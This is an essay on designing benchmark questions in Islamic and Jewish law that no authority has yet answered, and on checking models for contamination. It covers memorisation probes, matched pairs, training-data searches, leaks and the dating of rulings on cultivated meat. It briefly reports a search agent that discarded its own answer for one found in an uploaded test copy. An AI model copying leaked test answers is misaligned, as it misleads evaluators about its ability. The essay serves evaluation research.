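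| Disputed hit | Aisha thought the cotton fatwa settled the case. A specialist disagreed, because that contract did not fix the grade |
| Irrelevant hits | 31, mostly on whether fungus protein is lawful to eat |
| Specialists | Two signed statements, 5 October; one mentions an oral answer by a mufti outside the list, who allowed the sale |
| AI agent | Model version, prompt and log attached, 6 October; nine links, of which two did not exist and seven contained no ruling |
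| Not covered | Private letters and telephone answers; one Urdu collection from 2026 that the team could not obtain |
| Measured recall | 57 of 60 known rulings (95%; interval 86–99%) |
| Conclusion | No public ruling found from the four authorities, in four languages, by 1 October 2026 |
| Next search | Before each new round of testing |

The entry on the cotton fatwa is probably the most useful to a critic. It states which difference keeps the question open, so a Hanafi who thinks the grade is irrelevant can dispute that difference. Recording the missing Urdu collection is also useful, because if the team obtains it and finds a ruling there, the builder can see why the first search failed and recheck other questions that relied on that search.

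The builder should keep the full record private while the question is in use. Its list of near precedents is nearly the same as what a good answer would cite, so a model that found the record online would have much of the marking guide. The builder can publish the scope, the measured recall and the conclusion with the scores, because they don't reveal those precedents.

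## Testing whether a model is recalling or reasoning

The people who searched for existing rulings may have missed one that a model has learned, such as a fatwa in the Urdu collection that the flour team could not obtain. The builder therefore also has to check the model. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on models that write code, distinguishes between checks that compare test questions with the training data and checks that infer contamination from a model's behaviour. Most developers keep their training data private, so the builder usually has to rely on behaviour. It is often hard to tell contamination from generalisation this way, because a model may write the same answer whether it has learned it or worked it out.

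### Asking the model for a ruling

The simplest check requires only ordinary access to the model. The builder starts a new conversation with web search and other tools switched off, describes the legal issue, and asks the model to list any published rulings on it, with the authority, title or number, date and conclusion of each. The builder repeats the request several times in each language used in the search, and a person looks up every citation.

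A test question must be worded so that "none" is a possible answer. Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with false premises in their test. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa set for a salam contract. The source lists six, but Llama 4 Maverick supplied eight. Models accepted between 6% of the false premises (Claude Sonnet 4.5 without worked examples) and 86% (GPT-OSS-120B with worked examples). The question "Which fatwa forbids the flour sale?" could lead a model to make the same mistake, because it assumes that such a fatwa exists.

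Many of the citations will be wrong. When the same nine models, all now out of date, had to attribute statements to their sources, the best got 47% right. With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 27% of these questions, and no other model declined more than about 6%. Elmahjub and colleagues counted between 24% and 64% of the answers as hallucinated, but they counted every wrong answer this way, so some were ordinary mistakes.

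Other citations are too vague to check. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found that chatbots commonly quoted hadiths without the book, chapter or number, or wrote only that "scholars have stated" something. A chatbot can also attach a real reference to the wrong text. In an example from *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), the Arabic chatbot Fanar cited verse 2:282 of the Quran but linked to 65:2. A checker therefore has to read the source as well as confirm that it exists.

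If the model names a real ruling, the builder sorts it like any other search hit and, if the search missed it, finds out why. An invented citation is harder to interpret. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) notes that a correct conclusion can come with false support, so a model could remember what a mufti decided and make up the reference. If the model gives the same authority and the same conclusion in eight runs out of ten, that authority's rulings are worth searching again, even if the fatwa number is fictitious.

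When a model replies "none" after being asked to name a ruling on a test question, the builder can check how reliable that reply is by asking the model to name rulings that have been published. For example, a model might correctly answer 30 questions that have published rulings but name the ruling for only 12. That model could easily have learned a ruling on the flour sale without being able to name it.

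### Comparing answers with and without sources

When Broyde and Wolpe tried the priestly blessing question, they got only one answer without the texts and never tried texts on another subject. A better design puts the same question to the model in three ways, with ten new conversations for each:

1. with no sources;
2. with the relevant sources, which for the flour question are al-Quduri's conditions for salam and the ruling on the sale of one of two garments;
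3. with irrelevant Hanafi passages of the same length, language and style, perhaps on washing before prayer.

Graders then mark all 30 answers with the scoring sheet, without knowing which sources the model had. The irrelevant passages are there because any page of Hanafi law may prompt a model to write more like a jurist. The scores below are invented averages out of 10.

| No sources | Irrelevant sources | Relevant sources | Likely explanation |
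|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | The model lacked the law but could apply it |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Legal text improved the style or care of the answer, and its content added nothing |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | The model could not apply the law even when it had it |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The model had already learned the law, or a ruling on the case |

The last row is harder to interpret. A model should know the garment ruling, so a high score without sources doesn't show that it has also learned a fatwa on the flour sale.

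One way to learn more about whether a model is recalling or reasoning is to change the law that a question asks it to apply. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described to several models invented languages whose rules went against common patterns in ordinary text, without giving examples of correct output. The models' answers generally moved in the direction the rules required, and a few exactly matched the answer key for a translation. The researchers argue that plausible output doesn't reveal how a model produced it, so a test has to make the familiar answer differ from the one the instructions require.

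For the flour question, the builder could ask the model to assume a school that agrees with the Hanafis except that it lets a buyer who knows the grade of the goods buy them without knowing their variety. Under that rule, an unspecified strain is no reason to object to the sale. If the model still objects for that reason, it is repeating the Hanafi condition. Otherwise, it has applied a rule it could not have remembered, although it may still have recalled its answer for the real Hanafi school.

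A builder who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to words can also use CoDeC, a method introduced in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025). It measures how confidently the model predicts a text on its own and then after a few other texts from the same collection. The other texts usually help if the collection is new to the model, but if the model trained on it, they add nothing new and often lower its confidence. The contamination score is the share of texts for which confidence falls. Running CoDeC on Deoband's published fatwas would help show whether the model had trained on them. But the score describes a whole collection, and training on similar texts can also raise it, so it can't establish whether the model learned a particular fatwa.

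### Asking the model to fill in deleted words

This check tests whether a model has memorized the exact wording of a question. The builder deletes a detail that nobody could work out from the rest, such as the number of strains in the flour question, and asks the model to restore it. To learn how often a guess succeeds, the builder does the same with questions written that day, which no model can have seen.

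If a model restores, say, 31 of 50 deleted details from the test but only 5 of 50 from the new questions, the test has almost certainly leaked. If it restores 6 from the test and 5 from the new questions, there is no sign that it memorised the test questions in that wording. It may still have seen a paraphrase or a Hebrew translation, and the check can't show whether it learned a ruling from somewhere else.

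It is often better to test whether the model has memorised rulings on similar cases. For example, a model that can fill in unusual details removed from a published fatwa on a sale like the one in the test question has probably memorised that fatwa. The test builder should then make sure that repeating the fatwa would not earn a good mark on the question.

### The "Test of Time" study

A model that has memorised a test should do worse on questions that appeared after its knowledge cutoff, so researchers often take such a drop as a sign of contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons not to take equal scores as a sign that the test is clean.

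One study collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv between May 2023 and June 2025. A language model, o4-mini, turned theorems from 1,098 of these papers into multi-step questions, each with one definite answer. People checked 1,690 questions and rejected 47, which left 1,643. Eight models then answered them without web search. The models, all now old, came from four developers and had stated knowledge cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

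Scores rose after the cutoff by an average of 2.19 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78. All eight models did better on the later physics questions. In mathematics, six did better, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 16 results (eight models in two subjects) as independent even though the models answered the same questions.

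The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions by deleting five important terms from a paper's abstract. On 400 of the papers, three of the eight models were 0.7, 1.5 and 2.3 points less accurate after the cutoff. Drops that small could be chance, and one model improved slightly on one of the two other scoring measures. Three older models showed a clearer drop, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on papers from an earlier study.

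Rewording had a similar effect elsewhere. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on newer problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but the drop was no longer clear after o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions. When the researchers reworded questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99, and GPT-4's drop of 1.04 points became a rise of 2.81.

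Nobody outside the developers could confirm that the models in these experiments had trained on the source papers. The researchers therefore took 40 papers from the public training data of another model, OLMo 2, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank question and a generated question for each. They used influence functions, which estimate how strongly each training document affected an answer, to rank a sample of 10,000 documents.

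| Position of the source paper | Fill-in-the-blank | Generated question |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential document | 77.5% | 17.5% |
| Among the top three | 100% | 25% |

The model had trained on all 40 papers, yet the method usually failed to trace the generated questions back to them. Part of the difference from the fill-in-the-blank questions is expected, since those copy most of the abstract, and 40 papers is a small sample. But the result fits Zhang and colleagues' proposed explanation that rewriting the material stops a model from recognising it. They state that the absence of a drop does not rule out contamination.

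Changes in difficulty can also hide contamination. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores may have risen because recent papers contain more trivial results, which make easier questions. In a hypothetical case, memory raises a model's score on older questions from 60% to 70%, but the newer questions are easy enough for it to score 70% without memory. Comparing the two scores would not reveal the contamination.

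Religious law adds a third problem, because muftis repeat themselves. A fatwa issued after the cutoff may give the same answer as one issued ten years before it, so a model could recall the answers to questions from both before and after the cutoff.

A builder can still use the comparison on published rulings from the listed authorities. The builder should prepare a fill-in-the-blank version and a reworded version of each ruling, and report results for both. A drop that appears only in the fill-in-the-blank version suggests that the model memorised the texts. Later fatwas may also cover less familiar subjects, so the builder should compare rulings on similar topics.

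### Scoring matched pairs

Matched pairs depend less on wording, but their results depend heavily on how the builder counts them. In a test of 40 pairs, suppose the changed fact should reverse the ruling each time and the only answers are "valid" and "invalid". A model that ignores the fact gives the same answer twice, so it gets one question right in every pair and scores 50% on the questions, but it never gets both right. A model that guesses also scores about 50% on the questions, but it gets both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

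The results in this table are invented, and the row for guessing gives averages.

| Model | Questions right (of 80) | Pairs with both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the changed fact | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Guesses | 40 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Always reacts to the fact, often in the wrong direction | 40 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Mostly applies the rule | 68 | 29 | 10 | 1 |

Three of these models have the same score on individual questions, so the builder should report complete pairs as the main result. With 40 pairs, a model that guesses would complete 16 or more only about 3% of the time, so completing 29 is very unlikely to be luck. Allowing a third answer, such as "valid on a stated condition", cuts the share of pairs a guessing model would be expected to complete from a quarter to a ninth.

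Pairs in which the changed fact should not affect the ruling need a separate score. Suppose there are 20 of these, and a model recalls the published answer to the first question in every pair but reverses it whenever the facts change. It would answer both questions correctly in all 40 of the original pairs and in none of these 20. Its combined score would be a respectable 40 out of 60.

A model can still get both questions right for the wrong reason. It may have noticed an unusual word in the second version, or it may have learned the distinction from a book of furuq. Counting a pair as complete only if the model names the deciding fact helps with the first problem but not the second, which requires the builder to check such books.

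### Searching open training data

A few developers publish their training data, so a builder can search it directly. Most existing tools look for shared strings of words, and this works badly for rulings. Compare a sentence from the flour question with an invented line from a translated fatwa:

> The contract fixes the fungus meal's protein content, fat content and grain size, but lets the seller's software choose the strain. If the buyer has agreed to the grade of the meal, the seller may let a computer choose the kind.

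The second sentence nearly answers the question, but the two don't share even three words in a row.

Developers have the same difficulty when they remove test questions from their own data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a filter that looks for sequences of eight tokens (words or parts of words). The filter found 197,149 matches, most of them near-exact copies, but the report warns that it will miss paraphrased or translated questions. Two other papers on training data, *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) and *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), give similar warnings. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed major model releases and found that every method the developers named worked by matching text.

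*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a stronger filter built by NVIDIA. The filter first selects training samples that share words or meaning with a test question, and then a language model judges each match. To test it, the developers made more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two technical benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, and mixed them with a similar number of harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one harmless text.

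A builder can adapt this method to look for rulings instead of copied questions:

1. Search for the names of the near precedents and the legal terms, in every language in the scope.
2. Use embeddings to find the passages closest in meaning to the question and to each possible answer.
3. Have a language model sort the passages, and a specialist read any that it flags.
4. Plant reworded and translated copies of known rulings in the data beforehand, and report what share the search found.

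The published data may also be incomplete. The K2-Horizon team released 21.6 terabytes of training data but not its multilingual collection, which includes an estimated 512 billion tokens of Arabic as well as some Turkish, Persian and Urdu. A search of the released files would miss an Arabic or Urdu fatwa in that collection. A thorough search of one open model's data also reveals little about what a closed model has learned.

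### Reporting that the checks found nothing

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, is a good example of how to report a negative result. The developers scanned new training records for text shared with their evaluation questions and found no copies. But they had written some of those records to fix mistakes the model had made on the same evaluations, and several matched particular questions, including all five safety questions in one set. The report names the affected questions and says that scores on them are not independent tests of the model.

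A report on a religious-law test should be equally specific. The example below is an invented report for a closed model on a test that includes the flour question.

| Check | Access | Result | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for rulings on the flour sale, ten times in each of four languages | Chat, no tools | 14 citations; none led to a ruling on the sale | A ruling the model has learned but can't name; it named only 12 of 30 known rulings |
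| Compared ten flour answers each with no, irrelevant and relevant sources | Chat, no tools | Average scores of 4, 4 and 8 | A ruling that the model recalls only when the relevant texts remind it |
| Deleted 50 details from the test and 50 from new questions | Chat, no tools | Restored 6 and 5 | Paraphrases and translations |
| 40 pairs that should change, 20 that should not | Chat, no tools | Completed 29 and 17 | Distinctions learned from a published book |
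| CoDeC on each authority's fatwas | Word probabilities | Not run; no access | Signs that the model trained on those fatwas |
| Search of the training data | The data itself | Not run; no access | Any ruling in the data |

The table should include the checks that the builder could not run, because otherwise a reader may assume that they were run and found nothing. The report's conclusion could then read, "Four checks on this version of the model found no sign that it had learned a ruling on the flour sale. We could not examine its training data." The evidence would not support a claim that the model has never seen such a ruling.

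## What happens to a question once an authority rules

A question no longer counts as unruled once an authority on the builder's list publishes an answer. Models that answered it earlier keep their scores, but a newer model may have learned the ruling, and any model with web access can look it up. Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in a tank, is a good example of how long a ruling takes, because both Jewish and Muslim authorities have ruled on it.

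### Cultivated meat, 2013 to 2026

Nevins's *The Kashrut of Cultured Meat* (2017) answered the question for Conservative Judaism, whose law committee approved the responsum by 21 votes to 1. David Lau, then Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, ruled on beef from Aleph Farms, as Gross reports in *Kosher cheeseburgers?*. Singapore's Islamic Religious Council (Muis) published the decision of its Fatwa Committee in *Fatwa on cultivated meat* (2024), and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy followed with *Shari’ah Ruling on the Consumption and Marketing of Cultivated Meat* (2025). A second Conservative responsum, Brody and Aaronson's *The Kashrut of Cultured Chicken* (2026), deals with poultry.

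| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | Mark Post of Maastricht University presents a burger grown from cow cells |
| 2013–14 | Rabbis begin to debate the subject in the journal *Tehumin* |
| 14 November 2017 | The Conservative committee rules that the meat is kosher if the species is, and counts as meat |
| 2020 | Singapore approves the sale of cultivated meat |
| 17 January 2023 | Lau rules that Aleph Farms' beef is kosher and pareve (neither meat nor dairy), unless the company presents it as real meat |
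| 3 February 2024 | Singapore's committee permits cultivated meat if the species and every ingredient are halal and the product is clean and non-toxic |
| 24–25 September 2024 | The Fiqh Academy and Saudi Arabia's food regulator hold a seminar on it in Jeddah |
| 4–8 May 2025 | The Academy permits it under conditions that include supervision of the whole process |
| 20 November 2025 | Date on the Academy's English web page |
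| 13 May 2026 | The Conservative committee rules that cultured chicken is kosher and counts as meat |

How long a question lasts depends on which authorities are on the list. A question written in autumn 2013 about the burger would have lasted four years if the list included the Conservative committee, nine if it named only Lau, and more than eleven if it named only the Academy.

Which ruling came first also depends on what counts as a ruling. The Conservative committee ruled that cultivated meat was kosher five years before Lau did, but Aleph Farms' chief executive told CTech, in *Aleph Farms' cultivated meat is kosher and pareve*, that Lau was the first halakhic authority to do so. A Hebrew source sheet by Elazar Goldstein also lists the *Tehumin* articles, some by well-known Orthodox rabbis. Singapore's fatwa is probably not the first Muslim opinion either, since *A review of the discussions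 on cultivated meat from the Islamic perspective* (2024) covers a debate among Muslims that began with the 2013 burger.

### Copies, translations and mistakes

Lau's letter to Aleph Farms is dated 17 January 2023, and the ruling became public the next day. By 20 January a small American newspaper had printed the Reuters report, Rabinovitch's *Meat cultivated from cow cells is kosher, Israel's chief rabbi rules* (2023). On 20 January Abraham (2023) also discussed the ruling with readers of his website in *Cultured Meat*. In July the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* covered the ruling. The site Halal Focus picked up the article, and in August Religion Watch's *Could lab-grown meat be certified as kosher and halal?* (2023) summarised it in English.

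Singapore's decision spread even faster. The mufti announced it in a speech the day before the written text appeared, according to Mothership (2024). Two days after the speech, a Malaysian newspaper had reported the decision, and Singapore Polytechnic's *Facts about cultured meat* (2024) was summarising a Malay-language news item in English. A developer who removed only the official texts from a model's training data would leave all these accounts in it.

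Some accounts of rulings contain errors. Tasting Table's *Israeli Chief Rabbi Issues Religious Ruling On Cultivated Meat* (2023) at first credited David Lau's ruling to Yisrael Meir Lau, an earlier chief rabbi. The English version of Green's *Halachic Drama* (2023), about a lenient ruling by a city rabbi, describes cultured meat as "fur" because the Hebrew words for fur and pareve are spelled the same. Brody and Aaronson also seem to credit Nevins with a sentence that Israel365 News' *Chief rabbi rules* quoted from David Lau.

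A builder who searched for "pareve" would miss the page about fur. A model that credits Lau's ruling to the wrong rabbi may have learned it from a page like Tasting Table's.

### Leaks that test builders cause

Aleph Farms got its ruling by asking for one. Lau visited the company in November 2022, spent two months on its methods and the religious texts, and then wrote an 11-page answer. A test builder who puts the flour question to a mufti is making much the same request. The mufti may then publish the result, as Broyde did with his ruling on the priestly blessing. The jurists' promise to keep their answers private should therefore be in writing before they see any question. The terms below are invented:

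> While the question is in use, I will not publish, teach or post the question or my answer, or enter either into an AI tool. If somebody else asks me the same question, I may answer, and I will tell the test builder within a week. These terms end when the builder retires the question or on 1 October 2029, whichever comes first. I may then publish my answer under my own name.

The second sentence is there because a jurist can't reasonably turn away a person who needs a ruling. The end date should make the terms easier to accept, but the builder also has to retire the question by then.

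Test questions also commonly leak through the samples printed in papers about the test. Readers need to see a few questions, but the builder can print retired ones instead of live ones. Printing one question from a matched pair would spoil the other too.

Restricting access to the question file helps only a little. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, and GPQA, a science test, both restrict access to their official copies. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports open copies of both that other people had uploaded. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a unique code that lets developers recognise a test and keep it out of their training data.

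Testing a closed commercial model means sending the questions to its developer. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them or train on them, but the test's builder has no way to check. As a precaution, the builder can hold back 20 of 100 questions and use them only with models that run on the builder's own computers. If a new model run this way does much better on the other 80 than on the 20, and the two sets are equally hard, the 80 have probably leaked. With only 20 questions held back, this comparison will reveal only a large leak.

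### When the model searches the web during a test

Han and colleagues call it search-time contamination when an agent's web search turns up clues from the test itself. In May and June 2025 they ran three search agents from the company Perplexity, all now old, on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent had retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

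| Test | Questions | Contaminated, by agent |
|---|---|---|
| HLE | 2,500 | 3.36–3.44% |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.99–1.20% |
| GPQA | 448, each asked four times | 1.90–4.15% |

The researchers' overall figure of about 3% fits HLE best. Their counts for all three tests together come to about 2%.

In one HLE run, an agent worked out a wrong answer, found the correct one in an uploaded copy, and gave that instead. Accuracy on contaminated HLE questions was more than 10 percentage points higher than on the others for one agent, and 20 points higher for another. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%.

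If the fall was 15 percentage points, it would change a whole HLE score by only about half a point. But the method could detect only Hugging Face pages with the test's name in their address, so it would miss the same answer on a blog or in a paper.

In a later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked at what the pages contained. They gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba. The agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, an older test that exam-preparation sites copy widely, and for about 1% of those from the newer MedXpertQA. Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, but they base that estimate on only 149 HLE questions.

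Finding a question's wording without its answer didn't seem to help the agent. It got 61.7% of those MedMCQA questions right, compared with 84.4% when its searches turned up only links to likely sources of the test. The lower score may be because it searched longest on the questions that were hardest for it. When it found the answer but no close match for the question's wording, it got 97.5% right.

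A model cannot look up the answer to the flour question now, but it could if a fatwa on it were published. A test builder may still want to allow web searches, since jurists look things up, and exclude only pages newer than the closing date. Search engines' date filters do this badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the filters on questions about events that had since happened. Pages that got past the filter directly revealed the answer to 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

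One cause is that websites update old pages. For example, Abraham's exchange about Lau's ruling has comments dated January 2023, but its English text is a much later translation by GPT-5.4. El Lahib and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards or a frozen copy of the web with a known date. A builder could save relevant pages on the closing date and let the model search only those. Otherwise, testing without a network connection is safer, although network isolation also failed in a 2026 evaluation.

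### Dates to store with each question

The builder repeats the search in the novelty record before each round of testing, and perhaps every six months between rounds. Repeat searches are quicker because they mainly cover what has appeared since the last one. The builder should also watch what the listed authorities are preparing. The Fiqh Academy's seminar in Jeddah took place more than seven months before its ruling on cultivated meat, which would have been enough time to write a replacement question.

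If a search finds a ruling, the builder records the day the decision first became public, along with the dates of its adoption and official publication. The day it became public is the date to compare with a model's knowledge cutoff, because the press may report a ruling before the official text appears. Green Queen's *Leading Islamic Authority Approves Consumption of Cultivated Meat for Muslims* reported the Academy's decision in the same month as the meeting.

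Suppose a question asks whether Muslims may eat cultivated beef, and the Academy is the only authority on the list. The models below are invented.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Can the builder use the question offline? |
|---|---|---|
| A | June 2024 | Yes |
| B | January 2025 | Yes, though the model may have learned what the Jeddah seminar recommended |
| C | August 2025 | No, although the English web page has a November date |

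Singapore's fatwa of February 2024 could also have been in the training data of all three models, so a real list should have included the committee that issued it. Developers report cutoffs themselves, so a margin of a few months is also sensible.

The question is no longer valid for Model C, but it is still valid for Model A as long as A has no web access and its developer hasn't updated it. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), a test of factual knowledge, similarly sorts its questions by whether they come from before or after a model's cutoff. To compare A with C, the builder should use only questions that were still open at both cutoffs.

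Sometimes a repeat search finds an old ruling that the first search missed. The builder then has to remove the question from the past scores of every model that could have learned the ruling. This is easy if the builder has kept the marks for each question, but it can't be done from the totals alone.

A ruling on the same subject doesn't always settle the question. Nevins held that the ban on eating flesh from a living animal doesn't apply to meat grown from its cells, and Brody and Aaronson found that this covers chicken too. But birds give no milk, and the ban on mixing poultry with dairy comes from the rabbis, not the Torah. The committee did not explicitly decide whether people may eat cultured chicken with dairy until 2026, so a test question about that mixture could have stayed usable for more than eight years after the ruling on beef. Brody and Aaronson write that rabbis may have to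 reconsider if someone learns to culture poultry without a cell from a real bird, a case that would make a good replacement question.

### Comparing earlier answers with the ruling

A ruling also gives the builder something to compare the models' earlier answers with. The builder must be able to prove that nobody has edited those answers since the test. One way is to publish a hash of the answer file when running the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them.

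Comparing a model's answer with a ruling tests it against one authority's view, which may not be the view of the whole school. An answer that cultivated beef is "kosher, but meat" would match Nevins's view and seem to conflict with Lau's. But Nevins was considering cells from a living animal, while Lau's ruling depends on stem cells from fertilised embryos and covers only Aleph Farms' product. Orthodox writers also disagree among themselves. Kenigsberg and Zivotofsky, replying in a Hebrew journal to an article by Rabbi Yuval Cherlow, argue that benefits to the environment and animals can't replace a halakhic analysis of whether the meat is kosher.

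Muslim authorities may differ on which cells can be used for cultivated meat. The Fiqh Academy accepts cells from a live animal of a permitted species. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Could this apply to cultivated meat based on non-halal animals*, a Malaysian fatwa requires cells from a slaughtered animal. The person who posted it doesn't speak Malay, so a test builder would need to have the fatwa checked in the original Malay.

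For these reasons, the builder should report agreement with a named authority separately and leave the marks for reasoning unchanged. If Diyanet forbids the flour sale next year, an answer that allowed it and earned 8 points keeps those points. Comparing the model's reasons with the authority's is also useful. If a model's answer in 2022 had included the marketing of Aleph Farms' beef as a factor that could change the conclusion, it would have anticipated one of Lau's main conditions, even if its own conclusion was different.

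In an invented example, authorities rule on 27 of 100 questions over three years, and a model's earlier conclusions match 18 of the rulings, or 67%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 83%. If answering "permitted on conditions" every time would have matched 17, the model's 18 matches are hardly evidence of legal skill.

That kind of imbalance is likely in practice. All five rulings in the timeline permit the food, and Lau ruled because a company that hoped to sell it had asked him. Authorities probably rule sooner on products that people want to sell or buy, so the questions they answer first aren't a random sample of the test's questions. The agreement also means little if the ruling comes from a jurist who helped write the marking guide.

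### How many replacements to write

Suppose authorities rule on the same share *r* of the open questions each year. A test that starts with *N* open questions has *N*(1 − *r*)^*t* left after *t* years. The rates in this table are invented.

| Years since the test began | Questions left at 10% a year | Questions left at 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | 81 | 56 |
| 3 | 73 | 42 |

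To keep 100 questions in use, the builder has to add *rN* a year, which is 10 at the lower rate and 25 at the higher one. A builder who can't add questions later has to start with *N*/(1 − *r*)^*t* to have *N* left after *t* years. Having 100 left after three years takes 138 questions at the lower rate and 238 at the higher one.

The builder has to draft more than that, because some drafts will fail. If 30% already have a ruling and the jurists reject one in six of the rest, about 58% (0.7 × 5/6) will remain. The builder would then need 18 drafts to get 10 finished questions, and 43 to get 25.

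The builder won't know the loss rate in advance, and the first year gives only a rough estimate. If authorities rule on 7 of 100 questions that year, the true rate could be between about 3% and 14%. One meeting could also spoil several questions in the same test. The Academy session that ruled on cultivated meat, for example, also adopted the resolution on AI. A small stock of finished questions that no model has seen would replace those lost in a bad year.

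Replacements should also be of the same kind as the questions they replace. Suppose half of the 100 questions are about imaginary devices and lose 5% a year, while the other half combine familiar facts and lose 25%. After three years, 43 of the first kind and 21 of the second are left. Two-thirds of the test is then about devices, so a new model could score higher or lower than an old one just because the mix has changed.

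Fresh questions can greatly reduce how much models can answer from memory. LiveBrowseComp, a 2026 test of web research, uses only facts from the last 90 days. The Decoder reports that every model scored below 2% on it without web access, although people solved about as many of its tasks as of those in an older test, BrowseComp. But *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cautions that recent material isn't necessarily free of contamination. Each replacement question also needs its own search for rulings.

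A retired question can also become the first half of a new matched pair, since it now has a published ruling that states a reason. Lau's reason was that the cells came from embryos, so the second version could use cells from a cow's muscle. That version needs a new search for existing rulings. Tzohar, an Israeli rabbinical organisation, notes in a statement on cultivated meat that leading authorities had already disagreed about cells from living animals before companies began using embryos.
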